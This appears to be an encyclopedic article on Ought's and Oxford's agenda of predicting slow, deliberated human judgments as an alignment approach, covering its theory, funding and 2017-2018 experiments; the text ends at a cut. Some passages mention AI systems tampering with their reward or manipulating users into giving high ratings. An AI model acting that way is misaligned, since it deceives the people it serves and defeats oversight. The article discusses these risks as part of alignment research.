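# Predicting slow human judgments as an alignment research agenda: its rise, its decline and what language models change

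## What slow-judgment prediction is and who worked on it

Slow-judgment prediction means using machine learning to predict what a person would conclude about a question after long thought, research or discussion, when most of the data record only people's first guesses. Researchers at the University of Oxford and at Ought, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, began working on the problem around 2016 and stopped their experiments in 2018. They hoped this work would be a first step toward AI systems that act on people's careful conclusions rather than their first reactions.

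Their standard example was a remark by Mitt Romney, who was running for US president in 2012. Romney told an interviewer that as governor of Massachusetts he had not just slowed the growth of state government but had "actually cut it". Anyone can guess within seconds whether that is true. Jacobson (2012) checked the claim for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Mitt Romney said he "actually cut" spending as Massachusetts governor*. To answer with confidence, Jacobson first had to decide which budgets to count, because the state's fiscal years do not line up with a governor's term. Between fiscal 2002 and fiscal 2007, spending rose about 24% before adjustment for inflation, fell about 0.3% after it, and rose slightly as a share of income earned in the state. Jacobson consulted six outside experts, chose the unadjusted figure because Romney had not qualified his claim, and rated the claim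 False. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the measure took judgment, and another careful checker might have chosen differently.

### Fast, slow and considered judgments

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), the project's main report, defines a judgment as fast if it takes roughly 30 seconds or less and comes easily to most people. A slow judgment may involve extended reasoning, research, experiments and talking with other people. The report's examples include a jury's verdict, a doctor's advice after a thorough examination, and a researcher's rating of a paper after a close reading. The distinction resembles the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's between intuitive and analytical thinking, but it depends only on how long the person takes and whether they use outside information, so quick mental arithmetic counts as fast even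 though it is analytical.

A considered judgment is the answer a person would reach after enough reflection that more would not change it. Nobody can observe one directly. A slow judgment is the closest thing an experimenter can collect, but it may still differ from the considered judgment, because someone who has checked a claim for five hours might change their mind in the sixth.

*Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides by Evans from 2017, gives the example of an imaginary person called Alice who judges several political claims over increasing lengths of time. The figures, made up for illustration, are the probabilities Alice gives that each claim is true.

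| Claim | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 320 seconds | 540 seconds | After long deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney cut Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defense votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The machine has to predict the last column. On the Sharia claim, Alice's first answer is the same as her final one, so a 20-second judgment is as good as one that took days. On the Romney claim, her early answers move toward her final one. On the Keynesian claim, nine minutes of thought give no hint of her final answer. A useful predictor would have to learn to distinguish these kinds of questions.

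The target is Alice's conclusion, whether or not she is right, so a perfect predictor would reproduce any mistake she still makes after deliberating. In the slides, Evans responds to the objection that this is an odd target for questions of fact. He says that the researchers ultimately cared about judgments that depend on preferences, where no fact settles the matter, and that the "true" labels for political claims are themselves only expert judgments, some of them wrong.

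### The shortage of labels

Machine-learning systems of the time learned mostly from labelled examples (questions paired with the desired answers) and did best with a great many of them. But according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought's web page for the project, labelling one example with a slow judgment could take up to five hours of deliberation and research. At that rate, a million labels would take five million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 2,500 people. In five hours, one person could instead make 600 judgments of 30 seconds each.

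The researchers proposed collecting many fast judgments and only a few slow ones, training on both, and scoring the system only on how well it predicted the slow ones. A fast judgment serves as an error-prone label for the slow one. Other people's judgments of the same question can also help, much as a film service predicts one customer's rating from the ratings of similar customers (a technique called collaborative filtering). The approach is useful only if fast judgments carry some information about slow ones but differ from them often enough that the slow ones are still needed.

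A second difficulty is that the questions are hard, even when labels are cheap. A task is AI-complete if no machine can fully solve it without general, human-level intelligence. Ought thought that checking arbitrary political statements was plausibly AI-complete, since it requires language understanding, broad knowledge and real research. It said the same of predicting how much a particular researcher would like a brand-new paper, which requires understanding both the technical content and the researcher's taste. Evans and colleagues accepted that no algorithm available in 2018 would predict slow judgments accurately on all questions.

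They asked for calibration instead. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy. If half the statements in a quiz are true, someone who answers "50%" to every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no useful information. The team wanted a system that makes confident predictions where it has learned a real pattern and expresses uncertainty elsewhere, including on questions unlike any in its training data. Ought wanted this for safety, because a system that recognises an unfamiliar situation can ask a person for guidance or fall back on an action that is safe in any case.

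### Amplification and distillation

Two more terms connect this prediction problem to a larger plan for AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want). The first, amplification, means improving a person's judgment by giving them more time, helpers or AI assistance. Giving someone five hours and a search engine is a weak form of it. Stronger forms split a hard question into parts, give the parts to assistants, and have the person combine the answers.

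Distillation means training a fast model to reproduce the answers of a process that takes more time and resources. The model learns to go straight from question to answer without the intermediate work.

The plan alternates amplification and distillation. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) illustrates this with multiplication. Suppose a model can multiply single digits, multiply by ten, and add. During amplification, it works out 8 × 17 by adding 8 × 10 and 8 × 7. During distillation, it trains on many products worked out this way until it can give 136 in one step. The improved model then helps with larger multiplications, and the cycle repeats. However, a small network may be unable to learn to do large multiplications in one step, no matter how good its training data is.

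*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out the amplification scheme for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In the early rounds, amplification is weak and amounts to little more than extra time, so distilling its results is nearly the same problem as predicting a slow judgment. Ought hoped that algorithms developed on this easier problem would carry over to later rounds.

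### The people and the money

Owain Evans was the central figure at Oxford. He completed a philosophy doctorate at MIT in 2015, where one of his two supervisors was a machine-learning researcher, and then joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought. Before the slow-judgment project, Evans and Stuhlmüller had worked with Noah Goodman of Stanford on inferring people's preferences from choices distorted by false beliefs or procrastination. Chris Cundy, Ryan Carey, Zachary Kenton, Thomas McGrath and Andrew Schreiber co-wrote the 2018 report with them, and Neal Jean and Girish Sastry did important early work.

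Many of the ideas in the 2018 report came from Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, though he was not an author. He had already described how a sufficiently good predictor might stand in for a person's considered judgment, and the report cites his essays repeatedly. He also gave Ought money and later sat on its board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed him to its board.

Ought described its mission as finding "scalable ways to leverage machine learning for deliberation". In an end-of-year update, Ought (2018) explained that "scalable" meant that better machine learning or more computing power should make the method more helpful without requiring more data from humans. Slow-judgment prediction only partly meets that standard. A better algorithm gets more out of the same labels, but people still have to supply the slow judgments it learns from.

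The first funding came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Its grant programme awarded about $7 million, from Elon Musk and the funder Open Philanthropy, to 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Evans's share, acknowledged in the 2018 report as grant 2015-144846, was $227,212. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, the grant was for developing algorithms that learn people's preferences from their real choices without assuming that they choose well, rather than for predicting slow judgments. People procrastinate and plan worse routes than Google Maps does, so an algorithm that assumes they choose well will infer the wrong preferences.

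A closely related approach is to give people time to correct their own errors and then predict the corrected answer, rather than modelling the errors and subtracting them. Evans and Stuhlmüller had moved to this approach by September 2016, when *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016) listed "Predicting Expensive Human Judgments from Cheap Signals", a project with David Krueger, among the grant's current projects. The entry already contains the core of the agenda, which is to automate considered judgment by learning from proxies that are easier to obtain than deliberated answers.

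Open Philanthropy gave Ought $525,000 in May 2018 and explained its reasons in *Ought — General Support (2018)*. It regarded research on deliberation and amplification as important and neglected, thought Stuhlmüller would notice problems and change course, and saw some minor signs that the organisation was well run. It also relied on Christiano, its own technical adviser, who was enthusiastic about the plan and was making a separate grant to Ought. The grant was a bet on a founder and a general direction, so it is weak evidence of whether slow-judgment prediction in particular was promising. Open Philanthropy expected Ought to start with conceptual research and prototypes for decomposing and automating deliberation, which describes Ought's other main project better than it describes slow-judgment prediction.

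That other project was factored cognition, which tries to answer hard questions by splitting them into small pieces that people or models can handle without knowing the whole. Later funding also moved toward factored cognition. Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a second Future of Life Institute grant, of $225,000 for 2018 to 2021, with factored cognition in its title. Open Philanthropy gave Ought a further $1 million in 2019 and about $1.6 million in 2020, both times citing Ought's work on factored cognition.

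### A short chronology

The Future of Life Institute announced its grants in July 2015, and the slow-judgment project was under way by September 2016. Evans presented it at a machine-learning conference in the workshop talk *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* (2017). The main report is dated 13 July 2018. Three days later, Ought (2018) announced that it had found the slow-judgment dataset too flawed and would hold off on further work until it could use data from its factored cognition project. Ought then focused on factored cognition, finishing its last major series of those experiments at the end of 2019, and a write-up followed in January 2020. It next built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters and became a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise scientific papers. In September 2023, Ought (2023) reported that Elicit had become a separate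 company with $9 million in funding, and that it expected its own operations to be minimal for the next few years. The dates "2017 to 2019" fit the period in which the researchers publicly framed their work in these terms, from Evans's talk to the distillation projects that he, Saunders and Stuhlmüller proposed in July 2019. By then, active experiments on predicting slow judgments had been over for a year, and the three were not working on the proposed projects themselves.

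## Why a predictor of considered judgment looked like a route to alignment

The argument for predicting slow judgments goes back to a thought experiment of Christiano's. Suppose someone had an algorithm that could forecast the next observation in any series extremely well, and was trying to use it to build a machine that does what they want. *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano's essay on the website Arbital, proposes using the algorithm to predict the person's own considered judgment. The machine acts on the predicted answer to the question "What should the machine do?", so nobody has to write down a goal for it in advance. Most of the essay deals with what "considered judgment" means here and how to train the predictor.

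### A definition by fixed point

A person has a few days to answer a question Q. They may reason, write programs, run experiments, talk to a friend or consult a function J, which immediately returns an answer to any question. Christiano calls the resulting function R[J], so R[J](Q) is the person's answer to Q at the end of those days. R[J] should be at least as good as J, since the person can always ask J first and then think further.

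J reflects the person's considered judgment if J = R[J], meaning that the extra days of thought leave J's answer to every question unchanged. Unlike the earlier definition, this one lets the person look up their own considered judgment on any related question. Someone estimating the length of a flight could first ask about the weather, the crew and the congestion at the destination. Christiano calls the stable state a reflective equilibrium, a term the philosopher John Rawls also used. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls started from considered judgments, which people make in circumstances suited to moral deliberation, then looked for principles that might accommodate them. Christiano uses "considered judgment" for the end of the process.

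At least one such J always exists, provided that J may answer at random. For example, a contrary person might answer a yes-or-no question by asking J the same question and saying the opposite. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no from J can match that person's answer. But if J says yes with probability p, the person says yes with probability 1 − p, and the two probabilities are equal at p = 1/2. Christiano relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, under which a continuous map from a suitable bounded set into itself must map some point to itself. The theorem doesn't guarantee that J's answers at a fixed point are any good. If the person simply copies J, every value of p is a fixed point, including values that make J's answers worthless.

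Christiano's optimism rests on what a careful person could do with J. To find out whether White can force a win at chess, the person lists White's legal moves and asks J whether White wins from each resulting position. If J is right about those positions, the person is right about the original one. The person can recognize checkmate without J, so correct answers spread back from the end of the game to the beginning, as long as the person takes care with drawn games that loop. The same method works for a computation too long for anyone to run. The person carries it forward one step and asks J for the result of the rest. Questions like "How could I best get to the moon?" do not divide so neatly. Christiano thought that being able to consider every intermediate question would still be very powerful, but he was relying on intuition.

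Deliberation cannot supply missing facts. Without evidence, nobody can work out exactly what Mars weighs, however long they think. When facts are missing, the considered answer to "What should the machine do?" may be to run an experiment.

### Predicting 99% of the answers

The predictor works from a log L of past questions, each followed by the person's considered answer. Given a new question Q, it treats Q as the latest entry and predicts the next one, so J(Q) = Predict(L + Q). In 1% of cases, the machine also runs a training round. It draws a random question, the person spends a few days on it with J to consult, and the machine adds the question and answer to the log. If the predictions are perfect, J(Q) is what the person would write after consulting J, which is R[J](Q), so J meets the definition.

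For 1,000 questions, the person can expect about 10 deliberations. At two days each, that is 20 days of work, against 2,000 days (about five and a half years) to deliberate on every question. The person may consult J many times while deliberating, and the saving depends on each consultation using a single prediction and never starting a training round. If each consultation had a 1% chance of starting a training round and the person made 200 per deliberation, every deliberation would lead to two more on average, and the work would grow without end. Besides the 10 deliberations, the method needs a starting log large enough for the algorithm to predict the next entry as well as a person could.

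This first version fails once the predictor makes mistakes. Its training questions are random files, and almost all random files are gibberish. A predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and still be wrong about every question anyone would want to ask, because meaningful questions are too rare to affect its score. The person's reaction is also a problem, because someone who flips 100,000 coins and finds that they spell out a sensible question about scientific method will suspect something odd is going on. J would be predicting how people behave in that situation, which nobody can realistically test.

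Christiano's repair is to make the predictor generate its own training questions. Each log entry now starts with a 0 or a 1. After a 0 comes a question with its answer, and after a 1 comes a question alone. To answer Q, the machine computes J(Q) = Predict(L + 0 + Q). The 1% training round, which begins after J has answered some real question Q₀, then runs as follows:

1. The machine places a 1 at the end of the log and has the predictor produce a likely next question, Q.
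2. The person deliberates on Q, consulting J, and reaches the answer R[J](Q).
3. The machine picks at random one question, Q*, from those J has just answered. It may be Q₀ or something the person asked while deliberating.
4. With probability one half, the machine logs 0, Q and the person's answer. Otherwise it logs 1 and Q*.

The predictor learns from the entries marked 1 which questions people ask J, including the smaller ones that come up along the way. The person therefore spends effort on the kinds of questions J has to answer, and errors on those questions now count.

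Rare questions remain a weakness. If one question in 10,000 concerns something irreversible, 1,000 deliberations will probably include no example of it, and a predictor could have an excellent average score while being wrong about that question. Christiano's very powerful predictor would handle such questions, but a realistic one might not. He acknowledged that a realistic predictor would require many new ideas and more modest aims, though he was optimistic that even significantly subhuman predictors could produce reasonable behaviour. One of the new ideas was to use fast judgments, which are easy to collect, to help predict slow ones from only a few examples.

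### Christiano's doubts about the ideal

Even a perfect predictor would be of little use if people's considered judgments were poor. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction, since they would not know what to ask J. An adult with only a few seconds per question would do badly too, which raises the question of why an adult with a few days would do any better.

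Christiano replies that there may be a threshold of ability above which the process improves itself. Adults know to ask "How should I approach this question?", and a few days gives them time to use the answer. He thinks that with J's help an adult would probably play perfect chess, while the four-year-old would still play terribly. But chess is the easiest case, because its rules determine who has won. Political economy and ethics have no comparable test to show which side of the threshold an adult is on. Christiano adds that even if no threshold exists, our considered judgment is likely to be much wiser than we are. The same hope has returned in discussions of handing decisions to AI systems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that the first such systems need not be perfectly aligned or wise, as long as they are good enough to improve their own alignment and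 wisdom.

The other doubt concerns harmful fixed points. An answer V might act like a virus, leading anyone who reads it to answer their own question with V. If J answered every question with V, the person would too, and J = R[J] would hold. Christiano thinks this extreme case is unlikely, because people can answer some questions without consulting J and because V may not exist. He takes milder versions more seriously, in which a search through every possible proposal turns up one that is persuasive but wrong, and its influence spreads through the network of related questions.

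Christiano's remedy is for the person to scrutinize J's answers. Before reading an answer, they can ask J whether reading it would lead them into a mistake, and they can repeat important checks in different ways. He compares this to computing on unreliable hardware, where error correction works only if it removes errors faster than it adds them. Suppose 5% of steps go wrong. A check that catches four-fifths of those errors and introduces new ones in 1% of steps cuts the error rate to about 2%. If it introduced new ones in 5% of steps, the error rate would rise to about 6%. Nobody knows the corresponding figures for human deliberation, and here the checks rely on the same J whose answers may be wrong. If scrutiny proved insufficient, Christiano would limit the person to chains of questions that end in ones they can answer without J, so that no answer depends on itself.

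Jessica Taylor raised a broader objection to a later version of Christiano's programme in *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda* (2017). She argued that it depended on steps that were merely plausible, that no existing theory of reasoning with limited computing power implied it would work, and that showing humans fit such a theory would itself be hard. Christiano replied that he was aiming for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, backed by very good evidence.

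A commenter in the same discussion asked how such evidence could ever be enough, since nobody can observe where ideal deliberation on a philosophical question would end, or rule out rare cases in which the machine departs from it. Christiano answered that an aligned AI needs to be competent and to help people stay in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer, but does not need to share their preferences on reflection. This standard is easier to meet, but it weakens the case for predicting considered judgments in particular, because a system could predict many of them wrongly and still meet the standard.

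### Slow approval and cheap signals

In his 2017 slides, Evans applied the idea to an agent that chooses actions. The agent takes the action A with the highest R*(A), which is the approval a person would give A after slow judgment, such as five days of thought. The person considers progress on the immediate task, safety constraints and long-term effects. The design follows Christiano's "approval-directed" agents. In *Abstract approval-direction*, another Arbital essay, Christiano describes an agent that picks the action its operator would consider good "upon reflection".

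This differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. Such an agent may have reason to tamper with its reward now, because doing so could bring more reward later. An agent that chooses each action for the approval that action would receive has no such reason, unless the overseer approves of the tampering. On the podcast AXRP (2025), the host, Daniel Filan, and a guest discussed a recent training method built on this reasoning. In that method, the overseer looks ahead when judging a step, but later rewards do not affect the training of that step.

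Most developers have no five-day judgments to train on, only what Evans calls "cheap signals": quick human judgments, advertising revenue, stock prices or rewards that an engineer has written by hand. He writes Rc(A) for the score these signals give an action A. Because Rc and R* are correlated, a system that optimises Rc may at first also score well on R*. Evans expected the two to diverge eventually and equated that divergence with misalignment.

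The 2018 report by Evans and colleagues gives the example of a student looking for video lectures on a site that ranks them by clicks and likes. The student would prefer a ranking based on the judgment of someone who had traced each lecture's sources. Both rankings put an inaudible lecture near the bottom, so weak optimisation of clicks helps the student. But once only watchable lectures are left, a bolder claim or a more striking title may be the easiest way to gain clicks, and neither makes a lecture more accurate. Christiano and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction keeps up false appearances or manipulates people into giving high ratings.

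The correlation between the two scores does not determine how soon they diverge. If Rc is slightly wrong on every action, the action with the highest Rc will still be close to the best. The danger comes from actions on which Rc is badly wrong, because a stronger optimiser is better at finding them. Evans's slides do not report any measurement of this effect. To keep the project tractable, its algorithms only had to predict judgments of fixed questions, so no agent was searching for actions that would score well.

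Evans also required that optimising R* be competitive with optimising Rc on useful tasks such as running a voice assistant. The resulting system should respond about as fast, need a training set of similar size, and not take 20 times as long to train. Otherwise the safer target would be much less practical, and a developer might choose Rc instead. Slow judgments alone are too scarce to meet this condition, so the plan was to train on signals that were easier to collect as well.

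A system that met the condition might also be very capable. Evans and colleagues suggest that a system making thousands of human-like slow judgments per second could have superhuman abilities and remain interpretable to humans. If each judgment represents five hours of work, 1,000 judgments per second would equal about two and a half years of full-time deliberation every second. But each judgment would still be no better than one a person could reach in five hours. The claim about interpretability is weaker, because a person could understand the answer without knowing how the network reached it.

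### The AlphaGo analogy

Researchers already had an example of a fast network learning to imitate a slow process. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) presents DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept. The program learns a function p that suggests promising moves and a function v that estimates who will win. To choose a move, it explores possible continuations in 1,600 steps of tree search, guided by p and v. It then trains p to predict the move that the search settled on. A better p makes the next search stronger, which gives p a better target, and the process approaches a point where searching no longer changes p's suggestions. This has the same form as Christiano's J = R[J], with tree search in place of a few days' thought.

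| | Fast model | Slow process it imitates | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Move network p | 1,600 steps of tree search | Who wins the game |
| Slow-judgment prediction | Trained predictor | Hours of work by an unaided person | None required |
| Iterated amplification | Trained model | A person working with copies of the model | None |

The last column shows the analogy's main weakness. Every game of Go ends with a winner, even if both sides play at random, so real outcomes keep correcting the program, whereas a person deliberating about policy or ethics gets no such signal. When a commenter pointed this out, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He did not want to copy tree search, since using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He hoped that "think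 longer" would be a safer way to improve a system that already wanted, in some sense, to be aligned.

Slow-judgment prediction also lacks AlphaGo Zero's feedback loop, because improving the predictor does not make a person who spends five hours checking a political claim any better at it. It is closer to the original AlphaGo, whose first network learned to predict the moves of human experts. Evans's slides mention imitating both experts and search, but the project's data could support only imitation of experts.

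### How strong was the link to amplification?

Ought justified the project partly by its similarity to early distillation and partly by the need for calibration on unfamiliar questions. The similarity is close in the first round of amplification. In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, also on Arbital, Christiano describes an overseer, Hugh, who rates the actions of an agent, Arthur. Arthur mostly predicts the ratings, and Hugh provides a real one only some of the time. The scheme becomes a form of amplification once Hugh can consult Arthur before rating. At the start, Arthur has learned too little to help, so Hugh effectively works alone. Similarly, the model in the system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2018 begins by answering at random, and the first answers it can learn are those an expert reaches without help.

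In later rounds, the shortage of slow labels that the slow-judgment project set out to overcome matters much less. Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate how the expert splits a question and combines the partial answers. Together, the two models then produced as many training answers as needed. On five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, learning to split the questions took tens of thousands of examples, while learning the tasks from correct answers took tens of millions. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presents the technique as an alternative to supplying labelled data. The experiments used a hand-written program in place of the expert, so they don't show whether people can split real questions this way. If they can, amplification has little need for a method of making scarce slow labels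 go further.

Fast judgments also become less useful for predicting considered ones as people get better help deliberating. Someone's 30-second guess predicts what they will conclude after five hours better than it predicts what they would conclude with a thousand capable assistants. *Machine Learning Projects on IDA* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) reserves iterated distillation and amplification for tasks on which people cannot provide demonstrations good enough for superhuman performance. On such tasks, people could not produce the right label without help, however long they deliberated. The project's algorithms might still apply to these tasks if an earlier, weaker model's answers replaced the fast judgments, but that would be a different dataset with different errors.

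The questions would also change. Christiano and colleagues note that training must cover every subquestion that comes up, the same requirement that led Christiano to repair his first scheme. A collection of whole political claims contains Romney's statement about cutting government, but not the smaller questions a checker has to settle, such as which budgets count and how much prices rose.

Ought's other reason was calibration, which matters in every round of amplification. Amplification reuses a model's answers as parts of larger ones, so errors accumulate. If an answer depends on ten subanswers, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. A well-calibrated model's confidence levels would show which subanswers to check. But the 2018 experiments could not test calibration on unfamiliar questions, because their test questions were drawn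 at random from the same pool as the training data.

The case for slow approval does not depend on amplification. Steven Byrnes, a long-standing sceptic of iterated distillation and amplification, thinks no version of it would work very well. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) still tries to rescue the idea of an agent that judges its plans by its overseer's present standards. Such an agent might evaluate billions of plans, far more than any human staff could inspect, so it would need a learned substitute for the overseer. Byrnes asks what happens when that substitute and the real person disagree.

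## The 2017 and 2018 experiments

Every scheme for acting on predicted judgments depends on how well a machine can predict them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and their collaborators tested this twice. They first ran a pilot with paid workers, and Evans presented the results on 9 December 2017 at *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop held by Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues. The second study used volunteers and takes up most of the 2018 report by Evans and colleagues.

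### Two kinds of question

The team had to collect its own data. Public collections of film reviews, referees' scores for academic papers and court verdicts contain many slow judgments, but they don't record what the same person thought after 30 seconds or how long the person took. A referee might have spent ten minutes or two hours on a paper.

In the first task, Fermi comparisons, participants judged whether one quantity was smaller than another. The task is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for quick estimates. One question stated that the weight in pounds of $600 in quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328,000,000. A participant could reason that $600 is 2,400 quarters, which weigh about 30 pounds at 5.7 grams each. Canada covers about 3.85 million square miles, so the product is about 116 million and the statement is true. Someone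 who thought quarters weighed twice as much would still get the right answer. Participants could not look anything up, since that would have made the task trivial.

The second task, Politifact, used statements by US politicians and journalists, such as the charge that James Langevin had voted to spend $3 billion on an unwanted jet engine. Here participants could search the web, and the verdict of PolitiFact's fact-checkers counted as the correct answer.

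In both tasks, participants gave a probability that the statement was true and tried to keep their squared error low. The squared error is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An answer of 80% scores 0.04 if the statement is true and 0.64 if it is false. An answer of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The researchers wanted tasks on which human thinking resembles an "anytime" algorithm, which can give an answer whenever it is stopped and gives better answers the longer it runs. On many real questions, a person's first guess is somewhat accurate and improves gradually with more thought. Some thinking doesn't work this way. For example, someone doing a long calculation may have no idea of the result until the last step.

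### The pilot

The pilot used 500 questions for each task, and the correct answer was "true" for about half of them. A draft paper that Evans included in his slides describes the set-up. The team recruited 250 people per task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and screened out those who failed a standard reasoning test. On a Fermi question, participants gave a first answer within 5 seconds and could then revise it, with further deadlines at 20, 80 and 320 seconds. On Politifact, the deadlines were 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds. Fermi participants had a scratchpad, and Politifact participants had a restricted version of Google. Everyone received base pay, plus a bonus that depended on their squared error.

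Participants started with ten questions. Those who got at least 70% right could continue with another ten, so more accurate participants supplied more of the data. The team collected 37,562 responses in total, and each participant gave four per question.

The slides list about 150 judges in the Politifact group and 11 judgments per question, while the draft lists 250 participants and an average of 7 judgments per question. The draft's figures are safer because they fit the total number of responses. If 250 people answer an average of 24 Fermi questions, another 250 answer an average of 14 Politifact questions, and each person responds four times to each question, the total is 38,000.

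Accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest judgments to 79% for the slowest on Fermi questions, and from 56% to 65% on Politifact. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 51% and 52% of the time, respectively, so even the quickest judgments contained some information, though not much on Politifact.

Reversals were uncommon. On Fermi questions, participants moved from one side of 50% to the other in 13% of cases at the second time limit, 13% at the third and 6% at the fourth. The Politifact figures were 12%, 11% and 5%. These figures exclude anyone who started at exactly 50%, the most common first answer on Fermi questions. By the last limit, most Fermi answers were 0% or 100%, so participants spent much of the extra time forming an opinion where they had none at first. Few Politifact participants used close to the full nine minutes, so a "slow" judgment in these data may have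 taken much less time than the limit allowed.

### More accurate answers with worse scores

Participants became more accurate with time, but their squared error did not always fall. It fell on Fermi questions, mainly because the more accurate participants improved, but tended to rise on Politifact, where even the most accurate fifth of participants did not improve after about 200 seconds.

Accuracy can improve while squared error gets worse, because squared error also penalises unjustified confidence. Suppose someone says 60% and is right 6 times in 10. Their average squared error is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. After some research, they say 95% and are right 7 times in 10. Their error is now 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025, or about 0.27, which is worse than before and worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. Had they said 70%, their error would have fallen by 0.03 to 0.21,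 so overconfidence added about 0.06.

The agenda treats slow judgments as better labels than fast ones. On Politifact, the slow judgments were more often on the right side of 50%, but they scored worse on the measure that participants were trying to minimise.

Other researchers have found that searching the web can make people surer of wrong answers. Lau and Coiera (2008), in *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, asked university students health questions before and after they searched reliable medical sources. The students searched for about six minutes per question, and their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The share of wrong answers that they held confidently also rose, from 55% to 82%. But they gave far fewer wrong answers after searching, so confident errors fell from 199 to 137 out of 928 responses. The Politifact participants gained only nine percentage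 points of accuracy, too little to offset their added confidence.

Search can also lower accuracy when the results are poor. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments, in one of which people judged a false or misleading news article before and after searching online about it. Of those who had correctly rated it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to false or misleading. A separate experiment linked the increase in belief to low-quality search results. Popular false articles are harder to judge than most politicians' claims. The pilot's participants did become more accurate overall, but more time for research improves a judgment only if the person finds good evidence and recognises it.

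### Dividing a fixed budget

The pilot also tested how best to spend money on human judgments. The models had to predict the computed answers to Fermi questions and the fact-checkers' verdicts on Politifact statements, which the draft calls the most expensive judgments. The researchers assumed that each of these labels took seven minutes of human work. In that time, they could instead collect 84 five-second Fermi answers or 21 twenty-second Politifact answers.

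They kept the total cost fixed and compared two ways of dividing it. In the first, they collected 9.8 of the quickest human judgments for each slower one. In the second, they spent similar amounts on quick and slower judgments, which gave a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Evans concluded that time for research and calculation helped the models, which favours the second mix.

On Fermi questions, the likely reason is that most people said 50% after five seconds. Ten answers of 50% are little more informative than one about whether the statement is true. Pooling many quick guesses removes errors that vary from person to person, but it can't make up for a calculation nobody had time to do.

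The comparison used just 500 questions per task, and the slides plot the results as curves without stating the size of the gain, so it is weak evidence about the best ratio. The direction of the result is more useful because it counts against the simplest version of the plan, in which a developer collects as many snap judgments as possible and adds a few careful labels at the end.

### ThinkAgain and its volunteers

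Evans and colleagues found it hard to design a payment scheme that rewarded honest effort from Mechanical Turk workers. Workers could protect their score by answering 50% to everything, or raise it by secretly looking up the answers to Fermi questions. For the second study, the team instead used social media to recruit volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities.

The volunteers used a web app called ThinkAgain, which the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) advertised as a set of games that required no sign-up. In return for their answers, Ought gave players feedback on their accuracy and calibration. This removed the reason to cheat, but volunteers could leave at any time, and the median player answered only five questions.

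| | Pilot | ThinkAgain study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 250 paid workers per task | 619 volunteers (Fermi), 594 (Politifact) |
| Questions | 500 Fermi, 500 Politifact | 2,379 Fermi, 1,769 Politifact |
| Total time allowed, Fermi | 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds | 15, 75 and 255 seconds |
| Total time allowed, Politifact | 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds | 30, 120 and 480 seconds |
| Judgments | 37,562 | 18,577 Fermi, 7,974 Politifact |
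| Median questions per person | 11 Fermi, 10 Politifact | 5 Fermi, 5 Politifact |
| What the models predicted | The correct answer | The same person's slow judgment |

Each ThinkAgain player gave a fast, a medium and a slow judgment of a question. The three judgments came after successive periods of up to 15, 60 and 180 seconds on Fermi, and 30, 90 and 360 seconds on Politifact. A slow judgment could take at most four and a quarter minutes on Fermi and eight minutes on Politifact, whereas Ought had in mind five hours for a real slow judgment. Players could stop early, so a "slow" judgment of a very easy or hopeless question might take 30 seconds.

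The second study collected fewer judgments than the pilot and spread them over about four times as many questions. Since one judgment in three was slow, there were only about 2.6 slow judgments per Fermi question and 1.5 per Politifact statement. This left algorithms little data for learning how people respond to a particular question or how a particular person thinks.

In ThinkAgain's third game, machine-learning researchers rated how useful papers were for their own work. This was the only game about preferences, which were the project's ultimate concern. Too few researchers took part for the team to use the results, so all the published findings concern questions with a correct answer. Ought released the Fermi and Politifact responses, its models and the program that generates Fermi questions.

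### The task, stated formally

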